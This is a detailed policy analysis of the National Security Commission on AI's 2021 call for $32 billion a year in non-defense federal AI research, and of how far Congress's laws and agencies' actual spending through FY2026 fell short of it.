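# The National Security Commission on AI's 2021 Call for $32 Billion a Year in Federal AI Research

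## What did the commission ask for, and why $32 billion?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary, 15-member body that advised the United States government on what artificial intelligence (AI) meant for national security and the country's economic position. It delivered its *Final Report* to Congress and the president on 1 March 2021. In the executive summary, the commission asked the government to double non-defense funding for AI research and development (R&D) every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year (FY) 2026, which ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. Non-defense funding comes from agencies outside the Defense Department. The commission put this funding at about $1 billion in FY2020. It had reached roughly $3.3 billion by FY2025, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington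 think tank CSIS.

Congress created the commission in 2018 through Section 1051 of the defense authorization act for FY2019. According to NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report, its brief included national competitiveness, investment in basic research, workforce training, the risks of military use, and ethics. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The rest were technologists, executives, academics and national security officials, several of them from large technology companies with a commercial stake in AI. The commission could only make recommendations and had no money to distribute. It dissolved in October 2021.

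Congress funds programs in two steps. An authorization is a law that permits a program and sets a spending level for it. An appropriation is a separate law that provides the money, so only appropriations could have met the commission's $32 billion target. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, for instance, authorized AI research funding at several science agencies, but the agencies still had to wait for Congress to appropriate the money. Congress often appropriates less than it has authorized. SCSP (2024), a paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a successor to the commission, describes many research agencies receiving less than the CHIPS and Science Act and other laws had authorized. For its largest new proposal, a civilian technology agency, the commission asked Congress to "authorize and appropriate" funding.

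### From one doubling to five

The commission's first request was far smaller than $32 billion. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations*, a March 2020 memo, asked Congress to roughly double non-defense AI R&D funding, to $2 billion for FY2021. President Trump's budget had already promised a doubling by 2022, but the commission wanted it immediately. It also wanted the money added to agencies' existing budgets and warned against relabeling old projects as AI.

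That memo divided the money among agencies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, would get $450 million more. The Department of Energy would get $300 million, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) $125 million, NASA $75 million and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) $50 million, with another $100 million for fellowships. This adds up to $1.1 billion, but $100 million of the Energy Department's share was for its nuclear security arm, which is funded through the defense budget. The commissioners wanted an increase that "does not flood the environment" and described it as the first of several.

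In October 2020, NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* made further proposals on AI research. The commissioners dropped their earlier caution in the *Draft Final Report* of January 2021 (NSCAI, 2021), which called for doubling federal AI research funding each year to reach $32 billion by FY2026. They kept that figure in the final version two months later. On 12 March, four of them repeated the request almost word for word in their *Joint Written Testimony* to a joint hearing of two House subcommittees (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021).

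### The arithmetic

The final report has two versions of the schedule, which differ by a year. *Accelerating AI Innovation*, NSCAI's "blueprint" of detailed steps for Congress and the agencies, recommends doubling funding every year from a baseline of $1 billion in FY2020 to reach $32 billion in FY2026. But annual doubling from that baseline would reach $32 billion in FY2025. The *Funding Recommendation Table*, an appendix, lists an amount for each year.

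| Fiscal year | Doubling yearly from $1 billion in FY2020 | Amount in the funding table |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1 billion | none given |
| 2021 | $2 billion | none given |
| 2022 | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 2023 | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| 2024 | $16 billion | $8 billion |
| 2025 | $32 billion | $16 billion |
| 2026 | $64 billion | $32 billion |

The funding table fits the FY2026 date, which is the sensible one to hold Congress to. CSIS uses the same path, with $16 billion in FY2025. The year was probably lost because the FY2021 budget was already law by March 2021, so FY2022 was the first year the commission could hope to influence. The path then works if FY2021 counts as a second $1 billion year. However, the blueprint gives the administration's FY2021 request as $1.5 billion, which makes the first step to $2 billion a rise of a third rather than a doubling.

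The baseline for the doubling was a budget request, although the blueprint describes it as about $1 billion "spent" in FY2020. The figure comes from a budget supplement from September 2019, before FY2020 had started. The March 2020 memo describes it more exactly as $973 million in requested funding, of which $654 million was for work directly on AI and $319 million was for AI within other computing research.

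The table adds up to $62 billion over five years, with slightly more than half of that in FY2026. Such a target is easy to start on but very hard to finish, because the annual increase Congress would have had to fund grows from about $1 billion at the first step to $16 billion at the last. A note under the table describes all its figures as "initial estimates".

### What else was in the package

The largest companion proposal was a new agency, the National Technology Foundation (NTF). The commissioners thought NSF did well at basic science and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) did well at turning science into technology, but only for defense. No civilian agency turned science into technology at scale. The NTF would make grants to companies as well as universities, run prize competitions, maintain test facilities, and give part of its budget to independent program managers,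 as DARPA does. Its budget would rise from $1 billion in FY2022 to $20 billion in FY2026, compared with NSF's $8.5 billion in FY2021.

AI was one of eight technologies on the NTF's list, along with biotechnology, quantum computing, semiconductors, robotics, advanced networking, advanced manufacturing and energy, so it is hard to say how the NTF's $20 billion relates to the $32 billion for AI. The American Institute of Physics reported that part of the AI money would go through the NTF, and the funding table lists the NTF as one recipient. But the NTF's budget cannot be entirely part of the AI total, because in FY2023 and FY2024 it is larger ($5 billion and $10 billion) than the whole AI line ($4 billion and $8 billion). The two overlap by an amount the commissioners never stated. Adding them to get $52 billion would count some money twice, and treating all of the NTF's $20 billion as AI research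 would also be wrong.

The other AI programs in the blueprint are small and much more exact:

- Congress would pay for 30 more National AI Research Institutes, which are university-led centers with several partner institutions each. NSF had funded seven in 2020 and planned eight more for 2021, so 30 extra would triple the number. At $20 million apiece over five years they would cost $600 million, in three yearly installments of $200 million.
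- An AI Innovator Award would give individual researchers about $5.5 million over five years with no prescribed results, for up to 100 people at a time. The annual cost would peak at about $125 million.
- A companion award for interdisciplinary teams would start at $50 million a year and grow to $250 million.
- A National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) would give academics and students shared computing power, data sets and technical help, at an initial $30 million a year plus contributions from companies.
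- The Energy Department would get $25 million a year to build and maintain open data sets, and NSF another $25 million a year for a public store of machine-readable knowledge.

The money for the institutes would have been paid out before FY2026, and the other items on this list come to about $455 million that year, or 1.4 percent of $32 billion. For nearly all of the rest of the $32 billion, the commissioners named agencies and types of spending (grants, fellowships, infrastructure) but gave no amounts.

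The commission also wanted total federal R&D spending to reach at least 1 percent of gross domestic product. According to the draft, that share peaked at 1.86 percent in 1964 and had fallen to 0.61 percent by 2017. To get back to 1 percent, the blueprint proposes increasing spending by about $15 billion a year for five years. This is hard to reconcile with the AI schedule, under which AI funding alone was to grow by $16 billion in FY2026. That year, either combined federal funding for all other fields would have had to shrink slightly or the total would have had to grow faster than planned.

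### The chairs' $40 billion

A different number appears first in the final report. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work call "the $40 billion we recommend to expand and democratize federal AI R&D" a modest down payment, but they do not say what the $40 billion includes.

The $40 billion is probably the sum of $32 billion for non-defense research and $8 billion for the Defense Department. This is a fairly safe inference. The funding table has an $8 billion line for defense AI R&D, AIP reported that the commission wanted the Pentagon to reach that level by 2025, and nothing else in the table adds up as neatly. Five years of defense research at $8 billion a year would also total $40 billion, but that reading does not fit the word "democratize", which the commission uses for widening civilian access to computing and data.

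If this reading is right, the $40 billion is a yearly rate for the middle of the decade. The letter does not make this clear, and the comparison that follows makes it more confusing. Schmidt and Work point to President Eisenhower's 1956 highway program, a commitment of $10 billion, or $96 billion in 2021 money, and say that the country could surely make a similar investment again. But the highway figure was the total for a construction program lasting many years. The commission's civilian AI money would have come to $62 billion over five years, with spending still at $32 billion a year when the schedule ended. The chairs were open about the scale, though, and in the same passage they foresee "hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years", for digital infrastructure as well as research.

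### The case for spending more

The commission urged quick action because of competition with China. The commissioners wrote in the executive summary that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change, and that this was no time for "incremental toggles to federal research budgets". The chairs called China a peer in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications. These claims support a large and prompt response but not a specific amount, and in the blueprint the commissioners did not tie the $32 billion to any estimate of Chinese spending.

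The more concrete argument was that professors and students were leaving American universities for industry, which the commission thought would eventually leave too few people to teach the next generation. The draft cites a study that counted 131 AI professors who left universities for companies between 2004 and 2018, and 90 more who held posts in both. In 2019, 57 percent of new PhDs in AI and machine learning in North America went to industry. Pay was part of the reason, and so was the work of applying for grants. According to the March 2020 memo, federal funding for computer science had grown by 12.7 percent over five years while tenure-track positions had grown by 118 percent, and the success rate of proposals had fallen sharply.

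By its own figures, NSF funded $188 million of core AI research in 2019 and turned away another $178 million of highly rated proposals for lack of money. In 2018 it funded $165 million and turned away $185 million. It also had more than 30 proposals for research institutes that reviewers judged worth supporting but NSF could not afford.

Money for salaries would not have been enough, because the companies also had the computers. Big technology firms and a few elite universities could afford the processors and data that leading research needed, but most universities could not, a gap the commission called the "compute divide". The March 2020 memo puts the computing cost of a leading-edge model at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, which was already out of reach for many academic groups. The commission proposed NAIRR to address this divide. It asked for $30 million a year for NAIRR, against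 $32 billion for research as a whole, which is strikingly little given how often the problem comes up. The commissioners expected NAIRR to grow as it gained users, and some of the larger sum could also have gone to computing.

They also argued that companies would leave important research undone, because a firm answers to its shareholders and will not usually fund fundamental work with no product in sight. Machine learning had been that kind of work two decades earlier. The draft gives the example of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The field survived the lean 1990s partly because NSF kept funding the computer scientist Andrew Barto. The draft also cites a study that traced 82 percent of algorithms in use to federally funded nonprofits and universities, and 18 percent to private companies.

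I think most economists would agree that this last argument is the strongest, since underinvestment in basic research is the standard reason for governments to fund it.

The argument also holds regardless of what China does or how many professors stay at their universities. But it supports public money only for work that companies neglect, and most of the $32 billion was not restricted to such work.

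### Where the number comes from

The commissioners seem to have reached $32 billion mostly by doubling $1 billion five times. They chose a starting point, a growth rate and an end date, and these determined the total. In the blueprint, they never add up the cost of the research they wanted done.

The commission did offer one comparison, writing in its draft that $32 billion would bring AI spending "near to" federal spending on biomedical research. A footnote gives NIH's budget as $30 billion in 2010 and $41 billion in 2020, so the target was a little over three-quarters of NIH's 2020 budget. SCSP later made the same comparison, citing the final report, and pointed to mRNA vaccines and new drugs as the return on such spending. It called the $32 billion "a strategic spending goal – not a strategic end". The comparison shows that the government can sustain a research program of this size in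 a field it cares about, but not that AI research needed the same amount. AI research money would also be spent differently, mostly on computing and salaries rather than on clinical trials and laboratories.

The blueprint's NSF figures give one measure of unmet need. NSF turned away $178 million of good proposals in 2019, and 30 unfunded institutes at $4 million a year each would add $120 million. Even if the full $178 million is counted as a single year's cost, the total is about $300 million, or 1 percent of the target. This understates the need, because researchers don't write proposals for money they know isn't available, and because it leaves out AI work in medicine, energy and other fields. But the need would have to be about a hundred times larger than this estimate to justify $32 billion.

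The commissioners considered whether recipients could use the money well when they planned some of the semiconductor spending. Beside several of those proposals in the funding table, they noted that spending should rise "as absorptive capacity increases", but they added no such note to the AI line. Doubling AI funding each year would have made the start somewhat gradual, but the increases did not depend on how many trained people universities and laboratories could hire.

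Other bodies recommended very different amounts. VentureBeat's *White House advisory council calls on U.S. to increase AI funding* reports a 2020 recommendation of $10 billion by 2030 from the president's science advisers, and an earlier one of $25 billion by 2025 from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank whose figure also included defense research. A spread this wide suggests that nobody had a good method for working out the right amount. The commission had evidence for recommending more funding, but the amount was a judgment about how ambitious to be.

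### The research areas that bear on safety

The March 2020 memo had six priority areas for AI research, and the final blueprint has eleven. The commissioners picked them as important to security and growth but unlikely to attract enough private money. Four bear directly on whether AI systems are safe to use:

- Testing, evaluation, verification and validation, meaning the methods for checking that a system does what it should. The blueprint includes better ways to "explore, predict, and control" the behavior of a single system, so that several systems working together do not produce harmful surprises.
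- Robust and resilient machine learning, which covers systems that keep working in bad conditions and under deliberate attack. Research on fairness also falls under this heading.
- Risk assessment, with standard measures of how far people can audit, interpret and rely on a system.
- Personal privacy, through techniques such as computing on encrypted data or training a model across several organizations without pooling their records.

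The list has included testing and robustness from the start, and the commission later added risk assessment and privacy. It also includes more autonomous systems and progress "toward more general AI", and the eleven items are not ranked.

None of them had a share of the money. The closest was NIST's $50 million in the March 2020 memo, which was partly for testing standards and tools to measure what AI systems can and cannot do. In the final funding table, NIST is just one of the agencies that would receive part of the $32 billion. The table also has a few small items for testing outside the research line: $25 million for AI testbeds at NIST, and $1.2 million for independent centers to test national security systems that could affect people in the United States.

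The blueprint also assigns Congress the job of doubling the money and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy the job of steering it toward the priority areas. The office coordinates research across agencies but does not appropriate funds. Congress could have fully met the blueprint's request to it on AI research funding by providing the $32 billion, even with nothing set aside for testing or robustness.

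## What did Congress enact?

Congress passed its main AI research law, the National AI Initiative Act, as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. The law took effect on 1 January 2021, two months before the commission's final report. It created a national office to coordinate AI research across agencies and gave a legal basis to the AI institutes that NSF had already begun to fund.

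*AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* (Peterson, 2021) put the total Congress authorized for FY2021 at a little over $1 billion. NSF's share was to rise from $868 million that year to $1.06 billion in FY2025, and the Energy Department's from $200 million to $262 million. NIST's share was to reach $93 million by FY2025, for technical standards and work on the trustworthiness, safety, privacy and security of AI systems. The three shares add up to about $1.4 billion for FY2025, compared with $16 billion in the commission's funding table.

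When Congress set these goals, it had already nearly met them. Its FY2021 appropriations law let NSF spend up to the full $868 million on AI, the amount the agency had requested and twice its FY2019 spending. The final report did not influence that increase.

The commission can more plausibly claim credit for another part of the act, which directed NSF to set up a task force to plan NAIRR, the shared computing resource for academics. The commissioners had proposed a task force and a pilot in their March 2020 memo, but Stanford University was campaigning for a similar "national research cloud" at about the same time.

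### From the Endless Frontier Act to the CHIPS and Science Act

The bill closest to the commission's larger ambitions, the Endless Frontier Act, predated the final report. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, first discussed it at a conference the commission hosted in 2019, according to Peterson. He and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in May 2020. It proposed spending $100 billion over five years on research in priority technologies through NSF, which would be renamed the National Science and Technology Foundation. Ten months later, the commission proposed a National Technology Foundation with a similar purpose. The senators and the commissioners were in contact while developing the same idea, and it is hard to say who influenced whom.

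The Senate passed an expanded version by 68 votes to 32 in June 2021, and the House passed its own bill in February 2022. Negotiators merged the two into the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2022.

News coverage usually put the size of the act at about $280 billion, but Congress appropriated only $52.7 billion of that:

- $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories
- $11 billion for semiconductor research and development through the Commerce Department
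- $2 billion for the Defense Department's work on microelectronics
- $500 million for work with foreign governments on supply chains and telecommunications
- $200 million for training semiconductor workers

None of the $52.7 billion was for AI research as such. A tax credit for chip plants accounted for roughly another $24 billion. It needed no appropriation, because companies claim it on their tax returns. Nearly all the rest was authorization for science agencies, including $81 billion over five years for NSF, and later Congresses would have to appropriate that money one year at a time.

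Congress could both authorize and fund a program when it wanted to, as it did with semiconductors. The commission had called for "perhaps $35 billion" to revive domestic chipmaking. Congress authorized the chip programs in the same defense act that contained the AI initiative, and 19 months later it gave them more money than the commission had asked for. By then a global chip shortage was holding up production of cars and electronics, and manufacturers were ready to build plants in particular states. Nothing about AI research was as visible to members of Congress, and ChatGPT was still three months from release.

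### A directorate instead of an agency

In place of the NTF, Congress created a Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) inside NSF. TIP has a similar job to the one the commission proposed, investing in new technologies, including AI, and helping move research into commercial use. But the NTF would have been an agency with its own budget, whereas TIP has to compete for money with NSF's directorates for biology, engineering, physics and other fields. Senate appropriators have repeatedly reminded NSF that TIP depends on basic research in other fields. COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science funding, interprets this language as a warning not to build up TIP at the other directorates' expense in its *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026).

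The budgets differ even more than the designs. The commission wanted $10 billion for the NTF in FY2024. Congress authorized $3.35 billion for TIP for that year, and NSF allotted it $618 million in its spending plan. TIP had started with a one-time supplement, and in 2024 a Democratic staffer on the House Science Committee told the news site FedScoop that it was now in "starvation mode".

The NTF's budget was supposed to reach $20 billion in FY2026. For that year, the Trump administration requested $350 million for TIP, but Congress instructed NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5 percent from its FY2024 level. That should leave TIP with at least about $587 million, or about 3 percent of the NTF's planned budget.

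### NSF's shortfall

Funding for NSF as a whole fell steadily further behind the amounts the CHIPS and Science Act authorized. The figures through FY2025 come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), and the FY2026 appropriation comes from COSSA.

| Fiscal year | Authorized | Appropriated | Share of authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | no set amount | $8.5 billion | – |
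| 2022 | no set amount | $8.8 billion | – |
| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $9.9 billion, including a $1.0 billion supplement | 83% |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion | 58% |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion | 54% |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.75 billion | 49% |

The gap over the four years from FY2023 is about $25 billion. Inflation made it worse. In constant dollars, NSF's regular appropriation peaked in FY2020 and fell every year through FY2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness* estimates that NSF's core research programs, excluding TIP, lost more than $300 million in purchasing power between FY2021 and FY2023.

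Congress had also authorized rising budgets for NSF in 2002, 2007 and 2010, each time citing American competitiveness, and then appropriated less than each law authorized. If Congress had authorized the commission's $32 billion a year, it would probably have appropriated less than that too.

Part of the reason this time was a 2023 debt-limit deal that capped non-defense spending for FY2024 and FY2025. Matt Hourihan, a science budget analyst, told FedScoop that the caps explained why even President Biden's request for FY2025 was "a far cry from the CHIPS and Science targets". Congress then funded NSF for FY2025 at the previous year's level.

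For FY2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting NSF by 57 percent, to $3.9 billion. Congress instead provided $8.75 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* confirms that the law passed. COSSA called this "a significant win", although it was still a 3.4 percent cut and less than half the amount authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act. Science advocates were by then comparing the budget with the president's request rather than with that authorization.

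AI did better than most fields in that request. The administration wanted $655 million for AI at NSF, 3 percent more than in FY2024, but proposed cutting the computer science directorate by 65 percent. Senate appropriators told NSF to spend at least as much on AI as in FY2024, and the final agreement included that instruction. So Congress protected AI research at NSF but did not expand it. The FY2024 figure, about $636 million, was lower than the $868 million authorized for FY2021, though NSF may not have counted AI the same way in both years.

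NIST does much of the government's work on measuring and testing AI. In FY2024, members of Congress reserved so much of its budget for projects they chose that its core laboratory programs lost nearly $100 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### The AI institutes

The commission proposed 30 more AI institutes, which would have brought the total from 15 to 45. The National AI Initiative Act didn't set a number or a budget for the institutes. NSF and its partners funded 11 in 2021 rather than the planned eight. The network reached 25 institutes by May 2023 and 29 by mid-2025.

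The network of National AI Research Institutes has grown from 15 to 29, just under half of the increase the commission asked for. At the usual $20 million each, the 14 added institutes would have cost about $280 million over five years. Accenture, Amazon, Google and Intel helped pay for the 2021 round.

According to an opinion article in The Hill, published soon after the CHIPS and Science Act passed, NSF had been unable to afford 50 highly rated institute proposals the year before. Together they were worth $1 billion, more than the commission's whole request for institutes. Institute awards run for five years and are renewable, so by 2025 NSF had to decide whether to keep funding its first institutes or use the money to start new ones.

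### NAIRR

The NAIRR task force published its final plan in January 2023 and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, most of it for computing, data and other resources. The task force thought closing the compute divide, which the commission had identified, would take more than $430 million a year, about 14 times the $30 million a year the commission had proposed to start with.

Congress did not fund the plan. NSF instead started a two-year pilot in January 2024, using resources from federal agencies and from companies that included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, as Government Executive (2026) reported. Nvidia pledged technology worth $30 million, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud computing credits. The donations let NSF begin without a large appropriation, but the supply of computing depended on what donors chose to offer.

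By September 2026, the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private partners, according to NSF. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, counts about 900 research teams and educators among its users, across all 50 states.

For FY2026, the House Appropriations Committee proposed $25 million for the pilot and the Senate committee proposed $30 million. The final agreement provided $30 million, which is the amount the commission had wanted to start with five years earlier and about 7 percent of the yearly cost in the task force's plan.

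The pilot was due to end in January 2026, and NSF has been turning it into a lasting program. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids to run an operations center. The winner, announced in September 2026, was the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award of $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, pays for a national web portal, training, user support and coordination among the organizations that supply the computing.

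Much of NAIRR's computing will have to come from elsewhere. Bruch points to a large supercomputing facility that NSF is building in Texas, whose machines NAIRR users will need. The administration requested $201 million for its construction in FY2026, and Congress funded NSF's overall construction account at the requested level. If the facility got its full share, it received several times as much as NAIRR's own budget line, so the $30 million in that line understates what the government is spending on computing for academic researchers. In August 2026 NSF also announced plans to set up regional computing hubs with state and local governments, and these hubs will work with NAIRR.

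Congress has not yet passed a law authorizing NAIRR. The CREATE AI Act would establish it permanently, and hardly anyone in Congress seems to object. The House Science Committee approved a version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but Congress did not pass it before the term ended. Supporters reintroduced the bill in 2025 (FedScoop, *Bipartisan bill to codify AI research resource at NSF gets reboot*). The committee approved it again in June 2026, by 29 votes to 0.

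Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor. McDaniel (2026), in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, reported that the House went home early that month and was not due back until after the November elections. No vote has been reported since.

The bill's leading Republican supporter, Jay Obernolte of California, was also working on a broader draft with the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Roll Call (2026), it would combine a permanent NAIRR with limits on state AI laws and safety provisions for the most advanced models. Including NAIRR in a larger bill might help it pass, or might hurt its chances by tying an uncontroversial program to one of the most contested questions in AI policy. A law establishing NAIRR would make the program harder for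 a future administration to drop, but would not fund it.

### The 2024 Senate roadmap

The $32 billion target came back in May 2024, when Schumer, by then majority leader, published a roadmap for AI policy with Young, New Mexico Democrat Martin Heinrich, and South Dakota Republican Mike Rounds. They proposed raising non-defense AI research spending to at least $32 billion a year and cited the commission for the figure, according to *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024).

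The senators wanted to use emergency appropriations, which do not count against spending caps. With caps in force through FY2025, they had no other realistic way to find so much money quickly. Schumer also expected a defense program "probably about as large as the non-defense", which would have brought the total to about $64 billion a year.

The senators' $32 billion covered somewhat different things from the commission's. It included the AI institutes, NAIRR and AI research at several agencies, but also NSF education programs and regional technology hubs that Congress had authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act but not fully funded, as well as overdue repairs to NIST's buildings. Because the senators kept the commission's total while adding these other items, less of the money would have reached AI researchers.

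Congress passed no emergency appropriation for AI after the roadmap. The roadmap was a set of proposals for committees to turn into bills, and it needed support in a Republican House. Schumer's Democrats lost their Senate majority in the November 2024 elections, and in March 2025 Congress extended the previous year's funding through the end of FY2025.

That same month, President Trump canceled $234 million for NSF construction that Congress had labeled as emergency money, on the grounds that it was not for a real emergency. A president could have blocked the senators' $32 billion in the same way if Congress had approved it as emergency money.

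The table sets the commission's main requests beside the closest law and the money that followed.

| Recommendation | Closest law | Did money follow? |
|---|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research by FY2026 | None at that scale; the National AI Initiative Act, which came first, authorized about $1.4 billion for FY2025 | No |
| National Technology Foundation, $20 billion a year by FY2026 | CHIPS and Science Act, which created TIP inside NSF | Very little: $618 million in FY2024 |
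| 30 more AI institutes | National AI Initiative Act, with no number or budget | In part: 14 more by mid-2025 |
| NAIRR, starting at $30 million a year | National AI Initiative Act for the task force; CREATE AI Act not passed | $30 million in FY2026, plus donated computing |
| About $35 billion for domestic chipmaking | CHIPS and Science Act | Yes: $52.7 billion |

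## How close did spending come to $32 billion?

Federal agencies outside the Defense Department put about $3.3 billion into AI research in FY2025, when the commission's schedule called for $16 billion. For FY2026, when the target was $32 billion, the Trump administration requested about $2.2 billion. Congress gave the main research agencies much more than the administration requested, so the FY2026 total was probably near $3.3 billion again, about a tenth of the target.

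### How the government counts AI research

The official figures come from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates computing research across the government. An executive order in February 2019 required a consistent count of AI research, and NITRD began one with the FY2020 budget request. Each agency classifies its own spending.

NITRD divides AI spending into core and cross-cutting. Core spending funds work that is mainly about AI, such as machine learning, machine vision or chips designed for neural networks. Cross-cutting spending funds the AI part of work that is mainly about something else. For instance, an agency with a robotics program lists the whole program under robotics, then separately reports how much of it advances AI.

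The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, publishes the results in a yearly supplement to the president's budget. FY2020 has three different totals. The request was $974 million. The *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2021 Budget* (2020) gives $1,118 million after Congress acted. A year later, the *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2022 Budget* (2021) put the actual figure at $1,426 million, mostly because NIH, NSF and the Agriculture Department reported more. The commission used the request as the baseline for its doubling, so it started about a third below the actual figure.

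Both of those editions give a total without defense. Leaving defense out makes a large difference, since the White House's FY2021 budget put AI spending at DARPA alone at $459 million. Later totals combine defense and nondefense spending. GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement*, a summary for government contractors, includes DARPA and the military departments. NITRD kept the label "nondefense" on its website while listing Defense Department offices among the agencies it counted. Part of the rise in NITRD's total, from $1.5 billion in FY2021 to $2.9 billion in FY2022, is therefore defense money, even though the near doubling seems to match what the commission wanted to start that year.

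The table removes defense spending wherever the agency figures make that possible.

| Fiscal year | Commission's path | Non-defense AI research | Share of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none given | $1.43 billion (actual) | – |
| 2021 | none given | $1.53 billion (enacted) | – |
| 2022 | $2 billion | $1.67 billion (request) | 84% |
| 2023 | $4 billion | $2.47 billion (actual) | 62% |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.11 billion (actual) | 39% |
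| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.34 billion (estimate) | 21% |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.19 billion (request) | 7% |

From FY2020 to FY2025, spending grew about 2.3 times. The commission wanted it to grow 16 times.

### The latest figures

The last three rows come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (May 2026). It gives no non-defense total, but one can be calculated from its tables. The tables list the Defense Department under the administration's name for it, the Department of War, and list DARPA separately.

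| Millions of dollars | FY2024 actual | FY2025 estimate | FY2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| Cross-cutting AI | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| **All agencies** | **3,911.3** | **4,191.3** | **2,822.8** |
| Minus Defense Department, core | 359.4 | 429.9 | 340.3 |
| Minus DARPA, core | 322.3 | 323.9 | 241.8 |
| Minus Defense Department, cross-cutting | 123.9 | 100.7 | 54.0 |
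| **Non-defense** | **3,105.7** | **3,336.8** | **2,186.7** |

"Actual" means the final authority to spend, which can differ from the cash an agency pays out in the year. The totals include the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Without it, they would be about $3.05 billion, $3.25 billion and $2.10 billion. The totals also include supplemental funds, which Congress provides outside the regular yearly budget: at least $78 million in FY2024, for the Food and Drug Administration and NSF, and about $5 million in FY2025. Neither inclusion noticeably changes the comparison with a target of $16 billion or $32 billion.

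The CSIS estimate for FY2025 is also $3.3 billion, but CSIS gives no source for it. CSIS may have taken the figure from the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), which has a total of $3,316 million for that year. That total was a request and included about $676 million for defense, so if CSIS used it, the agreement with the later estimate would be a coincidence.

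### How much of the growth is real?

The council's 2024 supplement puts non-defense spending for FY2024 at $2.26 billion, while the 2026 supplement puts it at $3.11 billion, 37 percent more. NIH, NSF and the Energy Department account for more than three-quarters of the difference. The Energy Department's figure, excluding nuclear security, rose from $183 million to $408 million between the two editions. In the older edition, non-defense spending fell 8 percent from FY2023 to FY2024.

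The council doesn't explain the revision, though it notes that actual spending on high-priority research tends to exceed the request because agencies fund more proposals. But some of the change is almost certainly reclassification, and the clearest sign is in NIH's figures for large-scale data research. NIH counted 6.7 percent of that research as AI in the 2020 supplement, 9.6 percent in 2021, 30.5 percent in 2024 and 40.3 percent in 2026. Within each edition, the percentage is the same for all three years.

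NIH appears to apply a standard percentage and raise it from time to time, rather than adding up individual grants. Medical researchers took up AI quickly in these years, so a higher percentage may well be justified. Still, at the 2021 percentage, NIH's AI total for FY2025 would be about $400 million lower. Non-defense AI research has probably grown less since 2020 than the official figures show, leaving spending even further below the commission's path.

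### What Congress provided for FY2026

In May 2025, the administration requested $2.2 billion for FY2026, 34 percent less than the FY2025 estimate, even though it described AI as a priority. The council attributes the drop partly to the usual gap between requests and actual spending and partly to a search for savings across the government.

Congress funds agencies rather than AI research as a whole, and the agencies divide most of the money among fields. The Congressional Research Service found that NIH's research funding rose by $458 million (1 percent) in FY2026, while the Energy Department's fell by $92 million (0.4 percent). Those two agencies and NSF, whose budget Congress cut by 3.4 percent, provide about four-fifths of federal funding for non-defense AI research. If all three spent the same share of their budgets on AI as in FY2025, the FY2026 total would again be about $3.3 billion.

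That estimate is rough because the agencies could have moved money toward AI from other fields, as the administration wanted, or spent less than Congress gave them. The Congressional Research Service warned that canceled grants, frozen funds and staff cuts might disrupt their work. But spending would have had to rise almost tenfold in one year to reach $32 billion, and nothing in the agencies' budgets allows for that.

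From FY2022 to FY2026, non-defense AI research probably received around $14 billion of the $62 billion the commission called for. This assumes that defense took about the same amount of the FY2022 total as it did in FY2023.

### Which agencies spend the money

| Millions of dollars, core and cross-cutting | FY2024 actual | FY2025 estimate | FY2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 |
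| NSF | 825 | 890 | 517 |
| Energy Department, without nuclear security | 408 | 560 | 449 |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health | 136 | 158 | 50 |
| Agriculture Department | 109 | 111 | 99 |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | 60 | 86 | 82 |
| NIST | 52 | 56 | 54 |
| All others | 247 | 211 | 187 |

NIH is the largest funder, but more than three-quarters of its AI money is cross-cutting, and over half of that is for managing and analyzing large data sets. This research is useful, but the commission was worried about a very different problem, the shortage of funding for university computer science. NSF is the largest funder of core AI, with $549 million in FY2025, followed by the Energy Department with $401 million and NIH with $289 million.

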